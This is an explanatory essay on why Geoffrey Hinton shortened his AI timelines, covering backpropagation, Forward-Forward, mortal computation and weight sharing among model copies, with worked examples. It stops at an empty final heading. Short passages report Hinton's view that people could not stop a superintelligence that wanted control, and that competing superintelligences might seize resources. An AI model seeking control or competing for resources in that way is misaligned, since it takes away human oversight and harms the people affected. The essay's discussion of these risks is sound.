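# Why Geoffrey Hinton shortened his AI timelines in 2023: digital versus biological intelligence

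## What Hinton believed up to 2022, and the idea of mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who has worked since 1972 on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but in the spring of 2023 he announced that he now thought it would take 5 to 20.

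His main reasons are about how machines and brains learn, so they are hard to follow without some idea of how a neural network works.

### Networks, weights and backpropagation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons after the brain cells that inspired them. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number based on the total to the next layer.

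Hinton likes to explain this with a network that decides whether a picture contains a bird, as he did for Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. One neuron might have positive weights from three pixels in a column and negative weights from the three pixels to their right. It turns on when the left side is bright and the right side is dim, so it detects a small piece of edge. A neuron in the next layer can combine edges that meet at a point, which might be a beak. A later one combines a possible beak with a possible eye. The weights start out random, training adjusts them, and whatever the network has learned is stored in them.

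The simplest way to adjust a neural network's weights is to make one weight slightly bigger, run a few hundred pictures through the network, keep the change if the answers improve, and move on to the next weight. Hinton says this method would take billions of years to work. A large network has hundreds of billions of weights, and each would need its own experiment.

Backpropagation gets the same information for all the weights in one sweep. It computes the gradient, which is the list of numbers saying how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

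new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The work lies in finding the gradient for weights far from the output, and for that backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. The smallest example has one input x, one hidden neuron h and one output y, with a weight for each of the two layers and a target t that the output ought to match:

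h = w₁ · x  
y = w₂ · h  
error E = ½ (y − t)²

The gradient for the upper weight is (y − t) · h. The lower weight affects the output through the upper one, so its gradient is (y − t) · w₂ · x. If x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3 and t = 2, the hidden neuron gives 1 and the output is 3, which is too high by 1. The gradients are then 1 for the upper weight and 6 for the lower. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 2.99 and 0.44, and the output falls to about 2.63. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's input, which multiplies the lower gradient by the slope of that function at the hidden neuron's input.

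Hinton was one of the researchers who introduced this method in the 1980s, and nearly every large AI model since has used it to learn. But he doubted that the brain used it.

### The brain as the standard

For most of his career, Hinton's best argument for neural networks was that people have brains, so networks of neurons must be able to learn complicated things. When he arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student, nearly everyone in AI was trying to build intelligence out of logic and symbols, and his supervisor kept telling him that neural networks were the wrong approach. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he recalled promising to switch if he had nothing working in six months, and then asking for another six. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski invented a learning method called the Boltzmann machine. They found it so elegant that they were convinced the brain had to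 work that way, and they hoped for a Nobel Prize in medicine, he says in the Nobel Foundation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*.

TIME (2023) reported that Hinton had always believed the brain to be better than the machines he and others were building, and that making them more like it would improve them. With his history, he would naturally have treated every difference between a model and a brain as a likely defect in the model. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him as saying that a more brain-like AI would be smarter. His long timeline fit this belief, because if the brain was the better learner and nobody knew how it learned, machines had a long way to go. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gives his old estimate as up to 50 years. He told the Nobel interviewer that superintelligence had seemed far enough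 off that "we could worry about it later".

Hinton gave all these recollections after he changed his mind, and people tend to make their former opinions sound neater than they were. But his work in 2022 supports them, since he was then working on a replacement for backpropagation that a brain could plausibly run.

His doubts about backpropagation follow from the lower gradient in the example above. To change w₁, the network needs the value of w₂, a connection further up. It also needs the exact slope of the neuron's response and the input x, which it must have kept in memory since the forward pass. A digital computer has all three because it can look up any number it has stored. Ororbia and Mali (2023), in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, point to a lack of evidence that the brain stores neural activities for later use in adjusting connections, or that it sends error signals back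 along the pathways that carried the information forward. Timing is also a problem. In a conversation that the investment firm Radical Ventures published in late 2022, Hinton said that someone watching a video cannot stop every moment to run the visual system in reverse. Some neuroscientists think the brain approximates backpropagation by other means, and this dispute later became important to Hinton's argument.

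### Forward-Forward

In late 2022, Hinton presented an alternative to backpropagation, the Forward-Forward algorithm, at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real ("positive") data and one on false ("negative") data. For images of handwritten digits, a positive example is a picture with its correct label written into the first ten pixels of the border, and a negative example is the same picture with a wrong label.

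Every layer has its own objective. Its "goodness" is the sum of the squares of its neurons' activities, and training adjusts the layer's weights so that goodness is high on positive data and low on negative data. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, writes the objective as

p = σ( Σ aⱼ² − θ )

where aⱼ is the activity of neuron j, θ is a threshold, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p works as the layer's estimated probability that the data are real. If three neurons have activities 1, 2 and 0, their goodness is 5. With a threshold of 3 the layer gives the example a probability of about 0.88.

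The algorithm still uses a gradient, but only within each layer. A connection changes according to the activity at its two ends and the layer's total goodness, without using the weights of later layers. The algorithm rescales each layer's activities to a standard length before passing them on, because otherwise the next layer could get the answer from their overall size and learn nothing new. To classify a new picture, the network can try all ten labels in turn and choose the one that produces the most goodness.

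Hinton suggested that the two passes might correspond to waking and sleeping, with the brain taking in real data by day and processing negative data at night. When asked whether the algorithm brought him closer to understanding the brain, he said he hoped so, "although I may be the only person that thinks that."

Forward-Forward learns very nearly as well as backpropagation on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Hinton had reported an error rate of about 1.36 percent. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, rebuilt the experiment and got 1.37 percent, against 1.16 percent for their backpropagation network. Forward-Forward needed 63 passes through the data and backpropagation 20. They also tested both methods on sorting film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, where the error rates were nearly equal, at 15.14 and 15.3 percent.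 That result is weaker than it looks, because a separate program had already turned the words into useful numbers before either network processed them. Ororbia and Mali combined Forward-Forward with predictive coding, another brain-inspired method, and report that the hybrid did as well as backpropagation on image data.

MNIST is an easy test, though. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs in ten classes, Forward-Forward methods trail backpropagation by 10 to 20 percentage points, according to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025). Hinton's version classified about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and only 6 percent of images in CIFAR-100, which is harder still. A 2024 variant improved these results to about 73 percent and 50 percent, respectively. But Jaiswal and colleagues knew of nobody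 who had made Forward-Forward work on very deep networks or on anything more complex than CIFAR-10.

Depth may be part of the problem. Adamson trained networks of 2 to 32 layers on MNIST, 300 runs in all, and found that upper layers improved later than lower ones. This is expected when no information about the final error reaches the lower layers. They cannot adjust their output to suit the layers above, and the upper layers cannot improve until the lower ones produce useful output. Large language models have dozens of layers and learn from trillions of words, so the published tests provide very little evidence that Forward-Forward would work at that scale.

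### Mortal computation

Forward-Forward had a second purpose, which mattered more for Hinton's change of mind. It was meant to make learning possible on hardware whose exact behavior is unknown.

Digital computation works in exact symbols, so the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, traces this to the instruction set, a fixed list of operations that every chip of a given type must carry out identically, even if the chips' circuits differ. This separation of software from hardware is one of the most basic principles of computer science, but it is expensive because circuits must force every voltage to count as a 0 or 1, and factories must make billions of components that behave alike.

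Analog computation represents numbers as physical quantities. If a voltage represents a neuron's activity and a component's conductance represents a weight, the current through the component is the product of the two. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so the chip can compute a neuron's weighted sum without any arithmetic circuits. The drawback is that no two components are quite the same, so weights that work on one chip will give somewhat different results on another.

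Hinton proposed accepting this and letting each network learn to use the peculiarities of its own chip. In a passage of his 2022 paper that Kleiner quotes, he wrote that the resulting weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation is mortal and "dies with the hardware". Conventional software is immortal in the sense that anyone with a copy of the weights can run them again on another machine. Kleiner notes that the idea can be read modestly, to mean an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or more radically, to mean one that goes beyond what a standard computer can do. Hinton's argument about learning depends only on the modest reading.

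Mortal computation appealed to Hinton because it could use far less energy than digital computing. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard processor for training large models in 2023, draws about 7 megawatts at full power before any cooling, the same as 350,000 brains. In half an hour, the cluster uses as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years, about 3.5 megawatt-hours. The comparison slightly favors the brain, since the cluster also takes in far more text than anyone could read. *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (2015) puts the brain's efficiency at about 10¹⁵ operations per joule and treats the huge gap between brains and digital machines as a sign that the two compute in fundamentally different ways. Hinton told Radical Ventures that mortal computation "may be the only option" for a network with a trillion weights that consumes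 only a few watts. He imagined a toaster with the power of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, that would cost a few dollars. The chips would also be cheaper to make, because chips that learn to work around their own flaws do not have to be identical.

This toaster would seem remarkably stupid at first, since it would have to learn everything itself. Because its computation is mortal, nobody could train one machine and copy what it learned onto a billion others. Hinton compared the billion machines to a billion toddlers, each of whom has to learn from examples. For the same reason, he thought it was nonsense to hope for immortality by uploading one's mind. The weights in a brain are useless without that brain's own connections, delays and chemistry.

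The other drawback is that backpropagation no longer works properly, because it needs a perfect model of the forward pass and an analog chip cannot provide one. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) still describes backpropagation as poorly suited to analog hardware, where mismatched components put errors into the gradient. It adds that converting analog signals to digital form can use more energy than the analog computation itself. Forward-Forward and some other methods avoid these difficulties, but *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) finds that many of them are not necessarily competitive with backpropagation on digital machines. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a version of Forward-Forward with random on-off neurons could cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100. They based the estimate on a count of the multiplications and memory accesses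 the algorithm needs, and have not built the chip.

The choice between digital and analog hardware is less stark than Hinton's toaster example suggests, because engineers can train a network digitally and then transfer its weights to analog chips for everyday use. At scale, everyday use can account for more than 90 percent of a model's total energy and cost, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. The transfer loses some accuracy, and the chips need calibration, but the network is only partly mortal because the original weights survive on a digital machine.

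At Google, where he worked half-time until the spring of 2023, Hinton was trying to find out whether large language models could run on analog hardware at much lower power. During this work, he said in an interview excerpted on the notes page *Geoffrey Hinton*, "I began to fully realize the advantage of being digital." Thousands of digital machines can run the same network with the same weights, and what one copy learns can pass directly to all the others. An analog machine can only teach another by getting it to imitate its outputs, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process" in his abstract for a 2023 talk in Cambridge (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*). He already knew all this in December 2022, when he thought cheap hardware was worth the loss of copying. By February he was asking what it meant that brains had always had the same limitation.

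## The argument of early 2023 that digital copies can pool what they learn

### From February to May 2023

TIME dates the change in Hinton's thinking to February 2023, when he had what he called a "slow eureka moment." He came to think that existing digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, just not as big. He recorded an interview in Toronto on March 1, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2023), and CBS (2023) broadcast it on March 25. Prakash reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023) that Hinton said general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less and that computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves.

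Hinton was still working at Google then, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out on March 14, so Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, must be wrong to trace Hinton's "epiphany" to its release. Hinton did get a better example from GPT-4, which he used in several interviews in May.

The New York Times reported on May 1 that Hinton had left Google. On Twitter the same day, he objected to what he saw as an implication that he had left to criticize the company. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, 2023). Lazarus met him ten minutes after the news broke, and *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) gives a longer list of reasons. At 75, he found it harder to keep technical details in his head.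 He also wanted to praise Google's conduct, which would be more credible from outside, and he thought that people who work for an organization inevitably censor themselves. Headlines said that he regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus that he had no real regrets, because the decision had been wise at the time.

When Lazarus asked what had changed his mind, Hinton named PaLM, a large language model at Google that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. He had said in an interview from about 2016, the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton*, that it might be a very long time before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do.

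PaLM alone does not explain the timing, because Google presented the model and its joke explanations in April 2022, and Hinton was still promoting mortal computation that December. In a conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, covered in Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, he also described realizing how much faster neural networks share information than people do. PaLM convinced him that language models understood things, and the comparison with brains gave him a reason to expect them to overtake people.

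The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the network behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion, yet Hinton said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any person, in an interview summarized in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). One possible explanation was a better learning algorithm, which the next section covers. The other was that many copies of the model had processed the training text and pooled what they learned. In a BBC interview quoted in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023), he compared the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned.

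### "Two Paths to Intelligence"

Hinton laid out the whole argument on May 25, 2023, in a public lecture in Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence." His abstract, which CSER, one of the hosts, put online, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many machines can run exactly the same digital model.
2. These copies can look at different data and share what they learn very efficiently, by averaging their weight changes.
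3. Knowledge in mortal hardware, such as a brain, can only pass to another system by slow imitation.
4. Digital machines can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.
5. Therefore, large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

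Premises 1 to 3 do not depend on premise 4. Even if a brain learned as much from each example as a digital network does, it could not merge what it learned with what other brains had learned.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from acquiring knowledge to being more intelligent. In the BBC interview, Hinton said that GPT-4 eclipsed people in general knowledge but was not as good at reasoning. To connect knowledge with intelligence, he used the example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a rare condition that most doctors never meet. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he argued that such a doctor would also notice trends that nobody could see in a thousand cases. This is a good reason to expect better judgment wherever judgment depends on having seen many cases. It is less clear that it helps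 with a long mathematical proof, and for that kind of reasoning Hinton relied on how fast the models were improving.

He gave versions of the lecture for the next year. In July he gave it to language researchers under the same title but, according to the abstract of *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), spent more time on whether language models understand what they say. By October, when he spoke in Toronto, the title had become a question. In the abstract of the University of Toronto's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he wrote that chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person" because thousands of copies share what they learn. He added that digital intelligences are immortal and did not evolve, which should make them less prone to religion and war. But he thought people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control,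 so he called how to ensure that none ever wants it the most urgent research question. The abstract for his MIT lecture, Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, is nearly identical.

Hinton also told the Toronto audience that networks would learn more from video, and much faster if they could handle physical objects (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*). Sharing what they learned would then be especially valuable, since a thousand robots could each try something different.

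According to Gardels, Hinton warned at Oxford in February 2024 that superintelligences might compete for resources and that the most aggressive would win. This is in tension with the hope he had expressed in Toronto, because if competition selects among AI systems, they will have evolved after all.

### How copies share what they learn

Suppose two copies of a model both have a certain weight at 1.0. They read different texts, and the first finds a gradient of 0.2 for this weight and the second a gradient of 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the copies would separately move to

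1.0 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90  
1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80

The two copies average their results, and both continue from 0.85. If a single model had processed both texts before updating the weight, the average gradient would have been 0.3 and the new weight would have been the same, 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. This holds for every other weight too, so after the exchange each copy is exactly as it would have been if it had processed both texts itself.

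This only works if the copies are identical, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others. The tiny network from the previous section multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. A network with the weights 1 and 2 and another with −1 and −2 have both learned to double their input. But averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. Two brains have an even bigger problem, because they do not have matching neurons whose connections could be averaged.

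Developers use this kind of weight sharing to train nearly all large models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a network with 405 billion weights on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training took about 31 million hours of chip time, which is about 3,500 years for a single chip. Each copy of the network filled 128 chips, so at full scale Meta's 16,384 chips held 128 copies. Hinton's "thousands" of copies is too high for this case, but he is right that nobody could have trained such a model in a few months without sharing.

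More copies do not speed up learning in proportion, however. In the example above, the pooled weight moved from 1.0 to 0.85. One copy reading the two texts in turn, and changing the weight after each, would have moved it about twice as far. Averaging makes a step more reliable but not longer, and although engineers can compensate with a higher learning rate, this stops working at some point. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) and found that it roughly follows

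S = S₀ · (1 + C / B)

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, S₀ is the minimum possible number of steps, B is the amount of data the copies process together in each step, and C is a critical amount of data that depends on the task. When B equals C, training takes 2 × S₀ steps. With ten times as many copies, it takes 1.1 × S₀ steps, so ten times the hardware makes training less than twice as fast. C grows as a model improves, which is why developers of large models can use so many chips, but 10,000 copies never learn 10,000 times as fast as one.

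### Teaching by imitation

A network that cannot copy another's weights can still learn from it by distillation. The student network sees the same inputs as the teacher and adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. It minimizes

L = − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to answer i, and qᵢ is the student's probability for the same answer. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

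Ordinary training on labeled examples uses the same formula, but with a p of 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. The teacher's full set of probabilities contains more information. Suppose a handwritten 2 looks a little like a 3. The student's score for each answer gets a push proportional to p − q:

| Answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push from the label "2" | Push from the teacher |
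|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

For an image of a 2, the label pushes the student's probabilities for 3 and 7 down equally, while the teacher's probabilities push 7 down more than 3. The student therefore also learns that this 2 resembles a 3, and something about what 3s look like.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton and two Google colleagues, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, showed how much a student network can learn from a teacher's probabilities. They removed every 3 from the student's training images and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for the other digits. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3," it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. In a speech recognition experiment, a network trained on only 3 percent of the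 data got 44.5 percent of the test right with ordinary labels and 57 percent with a teacher's probabilities. A network trained on all the data with ordinary labels got 58.9 percent.

People do not get this benefit when they teach each other. According to *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks, Hinton describes human teaching as distillation, in which one person produces words and another learns by predicting them. The listener hears only the words the speaker chose, and never learns how likely the speaker was to choose each alternative. Language models have the same handicap when they learn from human writing, but they can read vastly more of it than a person can.

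### Trillions of bits against a hundred

Hinton often puts the difference in bits. He gives a sentence roughly 100 bits, as the summary site Stellar Moments reports. In an interview excerpted as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. That is only one bit per connection. If each weight is a 16-bit number, a full exchange is

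10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

This equals 160 billion sentences. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 25,000 years to say them all.

Hinton has given different figures for how much more efficient digital models are than people at sharing information. In the abstract of his 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol, he called them "millions of times more efficient", and Stellar Moments quotes him as saying billions.

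All these figures overstate how much useful information the copies exchange. The copies start from the same weights and run the same program, so the change in a copy's weights depends only on the data it has just read and cannot contain more information than those data. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take at most about 17 million bits to write down, which is about a million times less than the 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of the weight change they produce. The copies could send each other the text, but they exchange weight changes so that no copy has to study what another has already studied. People can send each other books, but every reader still has to read them.

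### Copies that train apart

In the example with two texts, the copies averaged their weights after a single step. If they train separately for longer, they compute their gradients from different weights, and the average no longer matches what one model would have learned from all the data. Eventually the copies may become as incompatible as the two networks that both double their input. Hinton's description of copies that learn separately and share instantly leaves out the need to synchronize before their weights diverge too far.

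How often the copies must synchronize is an experimental question, and recent results support Hinton's argument. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method called DiLoCo, in which each copy trains alone for hundreds of steps. The copies then average their total weight changes and apply the average with momentum, which carries the direction of earlier updates into the next one. Eight copies that communicated 500 times less did as well as copies that synchronized at every step. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents.

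In 2025, Charles and colleagues found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that DiLoCo worked better as models grew and, with good tuning, could beat standard training. The same year, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* reported similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, partly because the copies sent each other much less precise numbers. These results make sharing more practical than Hinton's argument required, since the copies don't have to be in one building with very fast connections. They also confirm that most of the bits in a full exchange are redundant. But the copies all had the same starting point and were soon synchronized again, so the experiments provide little evidence about merging copies that have spent a year in different jobs.

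### Chatbots in use, and people who write things down

Two days after the news of his departure, Hinton told a conference that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," as Brown reports. This is true of copies in training, but usually not of the copies that people talk to. Companies generally keep a chatbot's weights fixed while it is in use. If a user explains something to it, the explanation stays in that conversation or in notes the system keeps for that user, and other copies learn it only if the company later trains on it. AI agents that work in teams mostly send each other text, so they are limited to Hinton's 100 bits a sentence. Nothing in the hardware prevents companies from updating all copies continually, but they would have to deal with private information, false claims and deliberate sabotage by users.

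A deeper objection is that Hinton compares a model with one person, although people also pool knowledge. No doctor has seen 100 million patients, but the medical profession has, and it has journals, disease registries and specialists for rare conditions. Writing also has the properties that Hinton admires in digital models, since anyone can copy it exactly and it outlives its author. Chatbots got most of their knowledge from this human pool, so the fact that they know more than any one person does not show that they know more than humanity.

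Hinton's best reply is an example he used at Queen's University in Canada, according to Stellar Moments. If a thousand students each took a different one of a thousand courses and kept sharing their weights, after a few years they would all know the content of every course. A library cannot do that for its readers, because nobody lives long enough to read all of medicine, let alone chemistry and statistics as well. A connection between two fields can therefore go unnoticed for decades because no one person knows both.

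## Whether backpropagation beats the brain's way of learning, 2023 to 2026

Hinton's second reason for changing his mind applies even to a single model that shares nothing with other copies. In the PBS interview *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (May 2023), he said that ChatGPT had about a hundredth as many connections as the brain but knew thousands of times more than any person. In CBS News' *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he said this "suggests it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections."

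Hinton's estimate of the advantage changed from one interview to the next. Brown reports a factor of a thousand. Hinton said 10,000 at a panel in October 2023, according to a transcript by CBMM (2023), a research center at MIT. Nobody has measured the factor, but the argument only requires it to be large.

Hinton sometimes mixed this reason with the first one. He told PBS he had become convinced that the brain's learning algorithm was worse, and explained this by saying that brains cannot exchange information quickly. But slow exchange is a separate disadvantage from a worse learning algorithm. On a later podcast, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, he called AI a better form of intelligence because of sharing alone.

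The case for a better algorithm therefore rests on the connection counts, and it depends on what "better" means. A better algorithm could store more knowledge per connection, or it could learn more from a given amount of experience, which is called data efficiency.

### Knowledge per connection

On the first meaning, Hinton is probably right. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies containing a known amount of information. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would store 2 trillion bits. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits. By these figures, the model would store 2,000 times as much as a person, and 200,000 times as much per connection. Landauer's estimate leaves out skills such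 as seeing and walking, which must take up a large share of the brain's connections, so the true gap is smaller.

The models needed a lot of repetition to reach this density. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A person can often learn a new colleague's birthplace from a single mention.

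### Opposite problems

A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and 2 × 10⁹ seconds is about 63 years, so a person has

10¹⁴ / (2 × 10⁹) = 50,000 connections per second of experience

A model with 10¹² weights that trains on 10¹³ tokens has

10¹³ / 10¹² = 10 tokens per weight

A language model must fit a huge amount of text into relatively few weights, so each weight must help store many different facts. Backpropagation suits this task because it adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same error. The brain has many connections but little experience, so it risks overfitting, which means memorizing the quirks of a few examples and missing the general pattern. In O'Reilly's *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, Hinton suggested that neurons might fire noisily to guard against this, since people have many more parameters than data points.

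Hinton had done a similar calculation before he changed his mind. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), he counted each fixation of the eyes as one training example. With about 10 billion fixations in a lifetime, the brain has at least 10,000 connections for each. He tried the same ratio by training a network with about half a billion weights on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, and backpropagation still worked. He said this was because such a large network soon gets all the training examples right and then stops changing.

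This weakens the argument from connection counts that backpropagation is the better algorithm. If connections are plentiful and experience is scarce, a good learner should use connections wastefully, so the brain's low storage density does not show that it learns badly. Someone who hears and reads 40,000 words a day for 63 years takes in a little under a billion words, and the model has read about 10,000 times as much. If it knows only a few thousand times as much as that person, it has learned less from each word. The counts show that backpropagation is very good at compressing knowledge, but not that it learns more than the brain does from the same amount of experience.

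### Learning from less

The usual view is that people learn far more efficiently from data than large models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, and a large model trains on about 100,000 times as many tokens.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, made a different comparison in early 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibers between them and that each carries 10 bytes a second:

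16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A model's 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each are 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. He later lowered his estimate to 1 byte per fiber per second. Training sets had also grown, so the two amounts were then about equal.

LeCun's comparison is awkward for Hinton because people know a lot that is not in any text, such as how a cup will move when pushed, and a count of facts leaves this knowledge out. But the comparison also undermines the claim that people learn from very little. At LeCun's lower rate, a lifetime of vision provides about 40 bytes per connection, while a model trained on 10 tokens per weight, at about 3 bytes per token, gets about 30 bytes per weight. By this measure, the brain and the model no longer seem to face opposite problems.

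The answer depends on how much of the visual input is useful. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before, so the number of new things to learn is much smaller than the number of bytes. Children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason without any of this data. Counting bytes therefore makes children look much less efficient at learning than they are, though counting only words probably overstates their efficiency.

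Experiments with small training sets are more informative. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, many of them from speech to children and other dialogue. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning model picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 85 percent of the time, roughly the same as Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The winner did worse than Llama 2 on tests of comprehension, and it was trained on the same text hundreds of times, far more repetition than any child gets. A model trained with backpropagation can therefore learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Learning about the world seems to require far more text or some other source of information.

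In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford came closer to the brain's situation by training networks with up to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens, with several weights for every token. The standard recipe overfitted. When they pushed the weights toward zero about 30 times more strongly than usual and combined the predictions of several networks, they estimated that they could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. Part of the models' poor data efficiency therefore comes from how engineers use backpropagation, since for years they had more text than they could process, but a factor of five is still small compared with 100,000.

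### Hinton's replies

Hinton has two answers to the objection that models need too much data. The first is that people usually compare the wrong learners. At the CBMM panel, he said researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate learning from a little data with a network that starts out knowing nothing. The difference on a new task is much smaller if the undergraduate is compared with a large language model. A trained model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Hinton attributed the undergraduate's speed to a "very, very rich prior," meaning all the knowledge she brings to the task, and saw no reason why a machine could not have one too. Hamilton compares this to a professional physicist, who can absorb a new experimental finding much faster than a high school student.

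This is a good argument about what models can do, which is what matters for forecasting, but a weaker one about backpropagation. When a model learns from examples in its prompt, its weights stay fixed, so the fast learning doesn't use backpropagation. Backpropagation produced the ability earlier, during training on trillions of tokens. The undergraduate built most of her prior in about 20 years, with some help from evolution. That help must be fairly general, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 100 trillion connections. So the original objection still applies to building a rich prior, for which people seem to need much less experience than models do.

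Hinton gave his second answer at a conference in New York in May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He argued that a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, and the model can train on it without any new data. Hinton concluded that language models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data." He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated experts and then far surpassed them by playing against itself. He was also delighted by that morning's news that an AI had proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply.

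In Go, the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics a proof is either valid or not. A contradiction between beliefs is less informative because it shows that at least one belief is false but not which one. If a model believes that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, it could become consistent by changing the last belief to "penguins fly".

Two studies from 2025 tested related ideas by training models without correct answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues had a model search for labels for a set of questions that fit together well and did not contradict each other, then trained it on those labels. It did as well as a model trained on the correct answers at checking solutions to math problems and recognizing common misconceptions, but the method could only bring out concepts the model already had. In *Can Large Reasoning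 Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on. At first it improved about as fast as it did with the correct answers. After enough training, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and its performance collapsed.

Both results support a modest version of Hinton's claim. A model can get more out of what it has already read, but it needs some outside check to keep improving for long. Computation then substitutes for data, which is different from learning efficiently. AlphaGo Zero, which began with no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000. For forecasting, this inefficiency hardly matters where simulated experience is easy to generate, but it matters a lot in medicine or robotics,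 where, as Hinton says in the Stanford podcast, nobody can speed up the real world.

### What the brain might be doing

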